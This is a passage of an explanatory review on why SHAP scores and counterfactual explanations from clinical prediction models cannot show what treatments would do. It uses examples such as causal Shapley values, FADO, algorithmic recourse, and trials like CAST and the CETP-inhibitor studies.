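In an invented example, a model uses only hypertension and predicts a risk of 30% for patients who have it and 10% for those who don't. Half of all patients smoke, and 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have hypertension, so the average prediction is 18%. For a smoker with hypertension, the scores must add up to 12 percentage points, the difference between the average and the patient's predicted risk of 30%. If smoking causes hypertension, setting smoking to "yes" raises the expected prediction from 18% to 22%.

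| Method and assumed diagram | Smoking | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP, no diagram | 0 | 12 |
| Causal Shapley, smoking causes hypertension | 2 | 10 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, smoking causes hypertension | 4 | 8 |
| Causal Shapley, a third factor causes both | 0 | 12 |

The patient, the model and the data are the same in every row. The two causal Shapley rows differ only because the analyst assumed a different diagram for each, so the scores can't be evidence for either diagram. No row gives the full 8-point difference that smoking makes to the expected prediction (22% for smokers and 14% for non-smokers). The scores instead compare the patient with an average that already includes many smokers.

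According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing both kinds of score, users of either method must supply at least a partial causal ordering of the features. For causal Shapley values, they must also state whether a hidden common cause links the features in each group with no known order.

Partial causal knowledge can change a ranking considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. However, Heskes and colleagues found that asymmetric scores can also jump when an analyst adds an arrow to the causal graph that represents no effect.

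In medicine, even a partial ordering may be hard to justify. A model with 46 features, like the pneumonia model, has 1,035 pairs, and someone would have to decide for each pair whether one feature causes the other. Carriero and colleagues write that the necessary causal diagram is rarely available for clinical prediction models.

A correct diagram wouldn't solve the whole problem, because f(X) in the formula is still the model's prediction. In the kidney model, causal Shapley values would give smoking more credit, but setting insulin to "yes" would still raise the predicted risk, so insulin would keep a long bar.

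In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with linear effects and gave the method of Heskes and colleagues the true causal model. The method's scores had a correlation of only 0.59 with the true effects on the outcome. A related method, do-Shapley, explains the outcome itself instead of a model's prediction. It reached 0.95, but also needed the true causal model.

A more modest way to use medical knowledge is to group features that a treatment would change together. Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, point out that blood-pressure drugs often don't target systolic or diastolic pressure alone. They trained survival models on data from an American health survey. Systolic, diastolic and pulse pressure each ranked below an index of poverty when treated as separate features, but ranked above everything except age and gender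 when combined into one. Grouping makes the chart depend less on how many blood-pressure readings the data include, but the chart still doesn't show whether lowering blood pressure would prolong life.

### Learning effects from synthetic datasets

Flaxman and colleagues' own method, FADO, doesn't explain a prediction model at all. It is a neural network that takes a table of data and estimates the causal effect of every feature on the outcome, without a diagram from the user. For feature i, the target is

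τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ_Y

where −1 and +1 mean one standard deviation below and above the feature's average, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. A value of 0.5 means that raising the feature over that range raises the outcome by half a standard deviation.

To train the network, Flaxman and colleagues generated random causal models from 11 families, such as models with linear effects, curved effects or hidden confounders. They drew a table of 512 simulated records from each model and used the model to calculate the true effects. The network learned to predict these effects from the table alone. After training on about 1.2 million tables, it could estimate the effects in a new table in a single step.

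On new simulations with five features, FADO's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 in the linear family and 0.74 in the hidden-confounder family. Features with no effect are the most likely to mislead a doctor, and FADO's average error on them rose from 0.02 to 0.17 when there was a hidden confounder. In another set of simulations, Flaxman and colleagues compared FADO with SHAP and with LiNGAM, an older method that infers the direction of causation from the shape of the random noise.

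| Simulated data | SHAP | LiNGAM | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects, noise not bell-shaped | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Linear effects, bell-shaped noise | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Curved (polynomial) effects | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

FADO would probably handle some of the kidney model's problems better than SHAP. In a test with the same structure as smoking and hypertension, the indirect cause had a true effect of 1.08. FADO estimated 0.56, while SHAP gave it 0.08. When the data included a confounder, FADO also correctly estimated an effect of about zero for a feature linked to the outcome only through that confounder.

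But the kidney data did not include diabetes. Flaxman and colleagues tested this situation with real patient characteristics and simulated outcomes, adding a feature that was only a noisy copy of a hidden confounder. The feature's true effect was zero, but FADO's estimates averaged between 0.34 and 0.81 in magnitude, depending on the type of outcome. Ordinary regression did better, at 0.06 to 0.37. FADO might therefore give insulin a substantial effect too. It might also get the sign of age's effect wrong, because none of its 11 training families includes data restricted to a selected group such as hospital patients.

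The results on real data are mixed. One test used a marketing experiment that had randomly chosen which customers received an email. Flaxman and colleagues added a decoy feature equal to the outcome plus noise. SHAP ranked the decoy first, and FADO also gave it the largest effect, 1.03, although its true effect was zero. FADO estimated the email's effect at −0.01, while the experiment had found 0.22.

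Another test used a physical device in which researchers can set the lights and measure the effects. FADO gave its largest estimate, 0.92, to a sensor that has no influence on the outcome. It estimated the blue light's effect at only 0.66, when the true effect was 1.70. FADO's uncertainty estimates did flag the sensor as doubtful.

The most favorable result comes from 124 randomized trials, in which FADO's estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. CausalPFN, a network built to estimate the effect of one chosen treatment, reached 0.96. Randomization had already removed the confounding in these trials, so a simple comparison of the treated and untreated groups gives the treatment's effect. The result therefore doesn't show that FADO can find a drug's effect in ordinary hospital records, where doctors chose who received it.

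Flaxman and colleagues conclude that FADO ranks features reliably but doesn't estimate the size of their effects accurately. Their test with the physical device is a counterexample to the claim about ranking. The size of an effect also matters in medicine, because a doctor has to weigh a drug's benefit against its side effects. The main version of FADO handles at most 15 features and a larger version handles 64, but many clinical models use more.

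### When the same records fit different causes

A larger network or more training wouldn't remove all of these errors. Flaxman and colleagues show this with two variables, X and Y, that have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.6. The effect of X, as FADO defines it, is 1.2 if X causes Y and zero if Y causes X. Both cases produce exactly the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

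If both versions are equally likely, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.6, which is wrong in either case. Flaxman and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error from such data alone. An estimate from FADO can therefore be a compromise between incompatible explanations, and readers can't tell this from the number alone.

Extra assumptions can sometimes determine the direction of causation. If the effects are linear and the noise isn't bell-shaped, an analyst who fits the relationship backward will find that the leftover noise still depends on the supposed cause. LiNGAM relies on this dependence, which is why it did almost perfectly in the first row of the comparison and badly in the second. It also assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which is usually the most doubtful assumption for hospital records.

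Suppose that every patient with diabetes takes insulin and nobody else does, and that 30% of insulin users and 10% of other patients develop kidney disease. At least three explanations fit these data.

| Possible explanation | Users' risk with insulin | Users' risk without insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes causes the disease, and insulin has no effect on it | 30% | 30% |
| Insulin causes the disease | 30% | 10% |
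| Diabetes causes the disease, and insulin prevents some of it | 30% | 50% |

A prediction model trained on these records would have the same AUC, calibration and SHAP values in all three cases. A doctor needs the last column, but the records can't provide it because every patient with diabetes took insulin. Doctors can reject the second explanation only because they know from other evidence what insulin does.

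## Advice drawn from counterfactual explanations in heart disease, diabetes and cognitive decline

A counterfactual explanation describes the same patient with a few features changed and a better predicted outcome. Both predictions come from one model, so the improvement may exist only in the model, even though the explanation appears to offer the comparison missing from the insulin records. The salary experiment suggests that people readily take such statements as advice, and some researchers have proposed that doctors use the changes as treatment goals.

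### How software finds a counterfactual

The software starts with a patient's recorded features, x, and looks for the smallest change, δ, that moves the model's decision, h, across a threshold, for example from "high risk" to "low risk". In slightly simplified notation, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the problem as

minimize cost(δ) subject to h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), δ ∈ F, x + δ ∈ P

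The cost is the size or difficulty of the change. F is the set of changes a person could make, which excludes getting younger. P is the set of realistic records, such as those that resemble people in the data.

In their example, a bank approves a loan when the applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. She could qualify by raising her salary to $100,000 or her savings to $30,000. If the software measures effort by percentage change, it will recommend saving more (20%) over earning more (33%). Another measure of effort could produce different advice from the same model.

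A hospital can use a risk limit in place of the loan threshold. The formula contains the model's decision but not the patient's real outcome or any treatment.

### A smaller ST depression as a goal

In *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026) present a model that detects heart disease from 11 features with 94% accuracy on held-out records. As an example of a counterfactual explanation, they describe a high-risk patient whose prediction would change to "low risk" if ST-segment depression dropped from 1.8 to 0.4 and LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL. They write that these changes, if medically possible, would give doctors and patients specific goals to discuss.

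The ST segment is a short stretch of each heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. During exercise it can sink below its normal level, often because narrowed arteries supply too little blood to the heart muscle. A doctor can't prescribe a reading of 0.4. Treating the arteries may improve the reading, but so would getting off the treadmill sooner, which leaves the arteries as they were:

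narrowed arteries → ST depression ← effort during the test

Like the glucose reading in the breakfast example, ST depression is a sign of the disease, though a doctor may want to check it again after treatment.

This example was only an illustration that the model didn't produce, and LDL cholesterol isn't among the model's inputs. For a real high-risk patient, the software returned three alternatives, all of which changed the patient's sex. According to the paper, one of them also lowered the patient's maximum heart rate from 0.23 to 3.95 standard deviations below average. That is a fall from about 134 to 39 beats per minute. The lowest value in the data was 60, and a peak of 39 during exercise would be an emergency.

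Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that doctors can't act on a patient's sex. They suggest using the results to audit the model and to focus on realistic changes, mainly in blood pressure and glucose. The glucose suggestion may rest on a misreading. They report that fasting blood sugar changed from 0.56 to −1.80 standard deviations, but this feature can only be "yes" or "no" in the data, and neither answer corresponds to those values, which do match a change from male to female.

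Auditing the model is a better use of these results. If changing only a patient's sex helps turn "high risk" into "low risk", the developers have reason to check whether the model misses heart disease in women, who make up about a quarter of the records.

Explaining the model more precisely would not justify using these changes as treatment goals. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) compare a patient without heart disease to one who has it. Part of the change in the model's score comes from three features acting together, and they divide this part among the three. An equal split gives cholesterol a positive share, while their method gives it a negative one. They warn that the wrong sign could direct treatment at the wrong feature. Even the correct share describes only the model's score, not the effect of lowering cholesterol. They leave causal constraints to future work.

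### Targets for preventing diabetes

Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022), in *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, designed counterfactual explanations as a basis for advice. They used Canadian primary care records of 2,791 people who were later diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and 2,791 who were not. The ten features included age, sex, hypertension, fasting blood sugar, body mass index (BMI) and several blood fats, with measurements taken at least a year before diagnosis.

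Lenatti and colleagues' algorithm drew a boundary around each group and generated 10,000 artificial patients inside the low-risk region. For each high-risk patient, it chose the nearest artificial one as the target. It could not change age or sex, or remove a diagnosis of hypertension. They also shrank the low-risk region so that targets would not be right at its original edge. With the smaller region, the algorithm found targets for 882 of 1,361 high-risk patients.

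| Median change in the target | Fasting blood sugar (mmol/L) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hypertension | −1.25 | −4.9 | −5.3 |
| Women without hypertension | −0.50 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Men with hypertension | −1.31 | −7.5 | −2.2 |
| Men without hypertension | −0.80 | −2.4 | −2.0 |

Most of these changes look sensible, but some individual targets are strange in ways the medians don't show. For a quarter of the women without hypertension, the target BMI was at least 3 points higher than their own. A woman 1.65 meters tall would have to gain more than 8 kilograms to reach such a target. This can happen because the algorithm searches for the nearest low-risk point, and its limits allow that point to have a higher BMI.

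Lenatti and colleagues showed sample targets to seven clinicians, including two in primary care and one endocrinologist. They published two of the cases in full.

| | Woman, 63 | Man, 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting blood sugar (mmol/L) | 6.2 → 4.5 | 5.8 → 5.0 |
| BMI | 28.7 → 25 | 44.1 → 40 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 133 → 114 | 157 → 134 |
| LDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | 3.1 → 3.0 | 3.0 → 3.0 |
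| HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | 1.1 → 0.8 | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Triglycerides (mmol/L) | 1.5 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 2.0 |
| Total cholesterol (mmol/L) | 4.9 → 3.8 | 5.9 → 6.2 |

All seven agreed that the woman's targets were reasonable, even though one was to lower her HDL and the study's own SHAP analysis linked low HDL to higher risk. Three disagreed with the man's targets, mainly because a BMI of 40 would still leave him severely obese.

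His cholesterol targets are also odd. Total cholesterol consists of LDL, HDL and a remainder that usually rises and falls with triglycerides. His total is supposed to rise while LDL and HDL stay the same, so the remainder would have to rise while his triglycerides fall. It is hard to think of a diet or drug that would do this, or a reason to want it.

Lenatti and colleagues did not give the advice to anyone in the study, so they have no data on whether following it prevents diabetes. They report that 100% of the targets were "valid", but this means only that their algorithm classified the targets as low-risk. They suggest that doctors could see patients repeatedly until the algorithm reclassifies them, which would again measure success by the algorithm's prediction. They leave the causal links between the features to future research.

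A later review of computer models of individual diabetes patients, *Data, Process, and Data-Driven Representations of Digital Twins in Diabetes*, also mentions using clinician surveys and biomarkers from health records to assess counterfactual explanations. Neither can replace comparing patients who follow the advice with similar patients who don't.

Some of the advice is probably good anyway. Randomized trials have found that diet and exercise programs can prevent or delay type 2 diabetes in people at high risk. But evidence that these programs work doesn't justify giving one woman a blood sugar target of exactly 4.5.

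### Gait speed and cognitive decline

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, derive advice from features without computing counterfactuals. Their model uses brain scans, walking tests, memory tests and other measurements from 226 people in a long-running American study to sort people into four classes: normal, subjective cognitive decline, motoric cognitive risk syndrome, and progression to cognitive impairment or dementia.

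A table of rules then matches the predicted class and the features with the largest SHAP values to a recommendation. For example, if the model predicts motoric cognitive risk syndrome and gait speed is among the top features, the recommendation is aerobic and resistance exercise, along with training in doing two tasks at once. Clinicians can override the recommendation.

Gait speed had the highest average SHAP value of all the features, partly because slow walking is part of the definition of motoric cognitive risk syndrome, along with self-reported memory or thinking problems. A model that predicts this diagnosis should rely on gait speed whether or not walking faster protects the brain.

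Wang and colleagues write that the SHAP values don't show causation, and that existing guidelines, rather than the ranking, justify intervening on gait speed. They cite a Chinese expert consensus, World Health Organization guidelines, and studies in which combined physical and mental training improved cognitive function. If exercise helps, it may do so partly through better blood flow or mood, with faster walking as a side effect. The case for prescribing it would then not depend on how high gait speed ranked.

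The ranking therefore adds little to the decision. A doctor who knows that a patient walks slowly and has memory complaints could follow the guidelines without a SHAP chart. The model may still help doctors find people they would otherwise overlook.

The recommendations agreed with clinicians' decisions in 86.3% of cases in a retrospective comparison. This suggests that the rules reproduce ordinary practice, but not that patients benefit. A prospective study of 120 people also examines outcomes and is due to finish in the second quarter of 2027.

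### Three requirements behind "modifiable"

Developers often try to make advice safer by restricting it to modifiable features. The word can refer to three requirements:

- the feature can change;
- a specific action changes it;
- that action improves the patient's outcome.

Karimi and colleagues distinguish between the first two requirements. A credit score can change when a person's salary or savings do, but nobody can set it directly. Similarly, ST depression can fall only as a result of something else. The third requirement depends on the action as well as the feature.

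| Feature | Action | Does the action change the feature? | Does it improve the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex in the heart disease model | None | No | No |
| ST depression | Ending the exercise test early | Probably | No |
| Gait speed | Knee replacement | Often | Probably not, if the outcome is memory |
| Body weight | Diet and exercise program | Often | Yes, if the outcome is diabetes |

Whether a feature meets the third requirement can depend on the action used to change it. For example, weight loss caused by cancer is not diabetes prevention. A list of modifiable features is therefore incomplete unless it states what the doctor would do to change each one.

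### When the other features don't stay fixed

Counterfactual explanations often change one or two inputs and hold the rest fixed, so they can describe a patient who couldn't exist. In Liu and Ungar's survival models, for instance, pulse pressure is systolic minus diastolic pressure, so nobody can lower their systolic pressure while their diastolic and pulse pressure stay the same.

More often, a patient with the counterfactual values could exist, but no treatment would produce exactly those values. If a doctor opened the heart patient's narrowed arteries, ST depression might fall, but chest pain during exercise and maximum heart rate would probably change too. A prediction made by changing only ST depression would therefore not apply.

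Karimi and colleagues prove that making just the changes listed in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the record it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. Their alternative, causal recourse, replaces the change in the inputs with an action and uses a causal model to calculate the action's effects.

In the loan example, suppose that people save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount. The calculation has three steps.

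1. Find the personal amount from the applicant's record: $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate her savings: 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her score is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is enough for the loan. She needs a raise of only $10,000, not the $25,000 that seemed necessary when the software held her savings fixed. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as following the original advice to save $5,000 more.

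The same reasoning applies to treatments with several effects. A weight-loss program may also lower blood pressure and blood sugar, so a patient might need to lose less weight than a one-feature explanation implies. The body can also counteract a treatment. Karimi and colleagues point out that giving insulin doesn't switch off the body's own regulation of insulin, so the calculation should add the dose to the effect of that regulation rather than fix the insulin level at a chosen value.

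Causal recourse requires a detailed causal model with no hidden confounders. Even with such a model, its result still comes from the prediction model, a limitation it shares with causal Shapley values.

### Improving the prediction or the patient

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, show why this limitation matters. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid-19. The model considers vaccination and symptoms:

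vaccination → infection → symptoms

A visitor with a cough could take cough drops to ease her symptoms, and the model might then let her in, but she would still be infected. Causal recourse can recommend the cough drops because they change her symptoms, which changes the prediction. König and colleagues call this gaming the predictor.

Their own method chooses the least costly action that makes a good *outcome* likely enough. For an action a and a person with features x, it requires a high value of

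P(good outcome after the action | do(a), x)

Cough drops don't raise this probability, so the method doesn't recommend them but may recommend vaccination. It also wouldn't recommend an action that changes only the ST reading, if its causal diagram correctly shows the reading as an effect of heart disease.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four artificial or partly artificial data sets. On the three where gaming the model was possible and worthwhile, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved almost nobody's real outcome. In one of these, a model predicted programming skill, and both methods recommended only polishing a profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for instance by making more contributions. The improvement-focused method recommended earning a degree or gaining experience, which took more effort.

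In the fourth data set, every feature was a cause of the outcome. Causal recourse did help there, but only about half of the people who followed it reached a good outcome, because its target was a predicted probability of just over 50%.

The advice from the prediction-focused methods also tended to fail when König and colleagues switched to another model that fit the data about equally well. A patient who reached the recommended target could be classified as high-risk again after a routine software update, even though their health hadn't changed.

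Gaming the model makes even less sense for a patient than for a loan applicant, who at least gets the loan. A heart patient gains nothing from a lower predicted risk alone, and may lose follow-up care because of it. If many patients do this, the model also becomes less accurate. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes this effect when people follow advice that changes the prediction but not the outcome. For example, if patients routinely ended their exercise tests early, a small ST depression would no longer be reassuring.

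The improvement-focused method needs at least a correct causal diagram and no hidden confounders, and its individualized version also needs the full equations of the causal model. König and colleagues assumed correct causal knowledge in their experiments and note that it is rarely available in practice. Using the method for the heart patient would require knowing how much each treatment lowers the chance of a heart attack, and a doctor who knew that would already have most of the information needed for the decision.

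## Trials that treated a strong predictor: extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol

Extra heartbeats and low HDL cholesterol strongly predict death or heart disease, and randomized trials have tested whether treating them helps patients. Both predictors came from epidemiology, not machine learning. But the doctors and drug companies who tried to treat them reasoned like a doctor who treats the top feature in a SHAP chart: patients with this measurement do worse, so changing it should help them.

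### Suppressing extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, describe these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death and report that doctors often treated them with drugs. The treatment also seemed to make biological sense, since an extra beat might set off the chaotic rhythm that causes many sudden deaths.

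The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra beats saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had at least six extra beats per hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine on them and used heart recordings to check whether the drugs suppressed the beats. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had taken a drug that suppressed their extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked for them or to a placebo.

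The investigators soon stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. Echt and colleagues reported the final death counts after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

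The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them, even though testing had shown that they suppressed the extra heartbeats in each of those patients.

A second trial continued testing moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who didn't take it. In the long-term phase, arrhythmias caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests with moricizine and 42 with placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes the investigators' conclusion that this use of the drug was "not only ineffective but also harmful."

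The trials also suggest how doctors could have come to trust such drugs. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death than those whose beats were hard to suppress. They were less likely to have had heart failure or an earlier heart attack, but their risk was still 34% lower after adjustment for such differences. A doctor without a placebo group would have seen that patients who responded to treatment lived longer, and might have credited the drug. A prediction model could also have correctly identified lower-risk patients from their response to the drug.

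### Two ways that treating a predictor can fail

One possibility is that the predictor doesn't cause the outcome. Extra beats and death might both result from the damage that the heart attack left behind:

extra beats ← damaged heart muscle → death

The other possibility is that the drug has harmful effects that don't involve the predictor:

drug → other effects → death

If the effects simply add up, the drug's total effect on the outcome is

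total effect = a × b + c

Here a is the change the drug makes to the predictor, b is the effect of a one-unit change in the predictor on the outcome, and c is the drug's effect on the outcome by all other routes. If the predictor isn't a cause, b is zero, and even a large change in the predictor won't help. If c is harmful enough, the drug will do damage even when b is favorable. A trial can measure a and the total effect, but it can't separate b from c without further evidence.

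In CAST, a was large, because the drugs suppressed the beats. Having fewer extra beats is unlikely to kill anyone, so the trial strongly supports the explanation that the excess deaths came from c, meaning the drugs had other harmful effects. It doesn't show whether extra beats cause death, since the drugs might have prevented some deaths by suppressing the beats while causing more in another way.

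Echt and colleagues didn't know how the drugs killed patients. The drugs may have made ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, more likely to be fatal. Similar numbers of patients in the two groups (131 with the drugs and 129 with placebo) had a sudden death, a cardiac arrest or a nonfatal event that suggested ischemia, such as a new heart attack or worsening chest pain. But deaths and cardiac arrests made up 55 of these events in the drug group, compared with 17 in the placebo group.

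### Raising HDL cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) can deposit it in artery walls, while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) can carry it away. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) compared how well LDL and HDL cholesterol predict heart attacks. The odds of a heart attack were 1.54 times as high when LDL cholesterol was one standard deviation higher, and about 1.6 times as high when HDL cholesterol was one standard deviation lower. These figures would rank HDL slightly above LDL as a predictor.

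Low HDL also predicted heart disease in patients whose LDL was already low because they took statins. In theory, as NEJM Clinician put it, raising HDL in such patients "ought to prevent cardiovascular events." Drug companies developed drugs to do this by blocking cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. Blocking CETP raises HDL and usually lowers LDL too.

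Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested the first of these drugs in 15,067 patients. All took a statin, and a randomly chosen group also took torcetrapib. After a year, that group's HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and its LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%.

A risk model would have predicted a large benefit. In the observational data of Voight and colleagues, HDL that was 15 mg/dL higher was associated with 30% lower odds of a heart attack. The torcetrapib patients' HDL rose by about 35 mg/dL from an average of 49 mg/dL. If the association were causal and continued at such high levels, their odds of a heart attack would have fallen by more than half. Instead, the hazard ratio with torcetrapib was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 1.09–1.44) and 1.58 for death (1.14–2.19). The trial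 was planned to last about four and a half years, but the investigators halted it after a median follow-up of 550 days.

Torcetrapib had other effects that could explain the harm. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. But according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less, which weakens the blood-pressure explanation. That comparison isn't conclusive, because the trial didn't randomly assign patients to a large or small rise. Barter and colleagues also could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful. As in CAST, the result suggests that the drug had harmful effects. It leaves open whether HDL protects the heart.

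Evacetrapib, a later drug of the same class, gave a clearer test because it didn't obviously increase cardiovascular events. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, by Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, found that 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo had a major cardiovascular event over a median of 26 months, even though the drug improved cholesterol levels. The simplest interpretation is that raising HDL in this way does little to prevent these events, but a benefit and a harm of similar size could have canceled out, or the trial may have been too short to show a benefit.

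Anacetrapib was the exception. The limbic's *After 3 strikes a CETP inhibitor finally scores* describes REVEAL, a trial that randomly assigned 30,449 patients to the drug or a placebo in addition to statin treatment. After about four years, 10.8% of the anacetrapib group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of coronary disease, had a heart attack, or needed a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery. The relative risk was 9% lower with the drug, but deaths from all causes did not differ significantly.

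Anacetrapib doubled HDL, raising it by 43 mg/dL. That should have cut the odds of a heart attack by nearly two-thirds, by the same calculation as for torcetrapib. Martin Landray, who co-led the trial, told Medical Xpress (2017) that the large rise in HDL "did not appear to have much impact on risk."

The usual explanation for the benefit is that anacetrapib also lowered LDL. Non-HDL cholesterol, most of which is in LDL, fell by 17 mg/dL, or 18%. Press slides from the European Society of Cardiology plot anacetrapib's benefit against this reduction, alongside the results of statin trials. Landray noted that the benefit was similar in scale to that of other LDL-lowering drugs.

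The size of the fall in LDL is less certain. Slides from the University of Oxford (2017) give a drop of 41% with one laboratory method and 17% with another. Apolipoprotein B, a protein that indicates the number of LDL and similar particles, fell by 18%, which agrees better with the lower figure. A fall that small would fit the modest benefit. But anacetrapib changed both HDL and LDL in the same patients, so the trial alone can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

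The trial's length may also have mattered. According to PACE-CME, the two groups' results began to diverge only after two years, when the earlier trials were ending or already over.

Companies now develop CETP inhibitors mainly to lower LDL, as described in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025). In September 2026, the European Commission approved one of them, obicetrapib, to treat high cholesterol. The manufacturer must still submit the final results of a cardiovascular outcomes trial, according to *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (secwatch.observer, 2026).

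### Using inherited differences as a natural trial

A drug's side effects make it hard to isolate the effect of the predictor, the b in the formula. Mendelian randomization tries to estimate it from genetic variants. Each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene at random, and the child's later habits and illnesses don't change which copy it was. If a variant raises HDL, comparing people who have it with people who don't is therefore a little like a lifelong trial of higher HDL:

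variant → HDL cholesterol → heart attack

The comparison is valid only if the variant really changes HDL, has no connection to confounders, and affects heart attacks only through HDL. The estimate is then

b = (difference in log odds of a heart attack between carriers and others) / (difference in HDL)

Voight and colleagues first used a variant in the *LIPG* gene that about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers had HDL cholesterol that was 0.14 mmol/L higher, and their other known risk factors were similar to those of non-carriers. If HDL protected the heart as much as it appeared to in observational data, carriers should have had about 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Among 20,913 patients with heart attacks and 95,407 people without, carriers had almost the same odds as non-carriers (odds ratio 0.99 [0.88–1.11]).

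They then combined several variants into a score, using 14 variants for HDL and 13 for LDL.

| Change of one standard deviation | Odds ratio in observational data | Odds ratio from genetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher LDL | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |
| Higher HDL | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |

HDL and LDL predicted heart attacks about equally well, but only LDL was still associated with them in the genetic comparison. The genetic estimate for LDL was larger than the observational one, perhaps because carriers of LDL-raising variants have high LDL from birth. For HDL, the confidence interval of the genetic estimate excludes an effect as large as the observational one but includes a moderate benefit.

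Later data changed the result for *LIPG*. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* (Thomas, Wei and Tall, 2021) included about six times as many patients with coronary disease. The odds ratio for the same variant was 0.90 (0.86–0.95), close to the 0.87 that Voight and colleagues had expected if HDL were protective. But the results for variants in other genes were the opposite.

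| Gene whose variants raise HDL | Odds ratio for coronary disease per standard deviation of HDL |
|---|---|
| *LIPG* (the variant above) | 0.64 (0.51–0.80) |
| *LCAT* | 1.28 (1.19–1.37) |
| *LIPC* | 1.28 (1.13–1.44) |

There may be no single value of b for HDL, because the effect depends on how HDL rises. Thomas and colleagues propose that the HDL level is a proxy for the removal of cholesterol from artery walls, which doctors don't routinely measure. The *LIPG* variant may improve that removal, while the variants in the other two genes raise HDL without improving it. A drug could likewise raise HDL with or without improving removal.

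The genetic evidence also has weaknesses. About 31% of the HDL variants that Thomas and colleagues examined also affected body weight, diabetes or blood pressure, and 47% affected triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. Such a variant can influence heart disease without acting through HDL. Even the *LIPG* variant is less specific than it once seemed. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* links it to higher triglycerides, which might hide some of the benefit of its other effects.

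A trial presented in November 2026 shows that strong genetic evidence doesn't guarantee a successful treatment either. Lipoprotein(a) is an LDL-like particle whose level depends mostly on a person's genes. In the study by Voight and colleagues, a variant that raises lipoprotein(a) was associated with a 72% higher risk of a heart attack, the largest increase among the ten variants they tested for LDL. The drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). But Campbell (2026) reports in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* that the drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events among the 8,323 patients.

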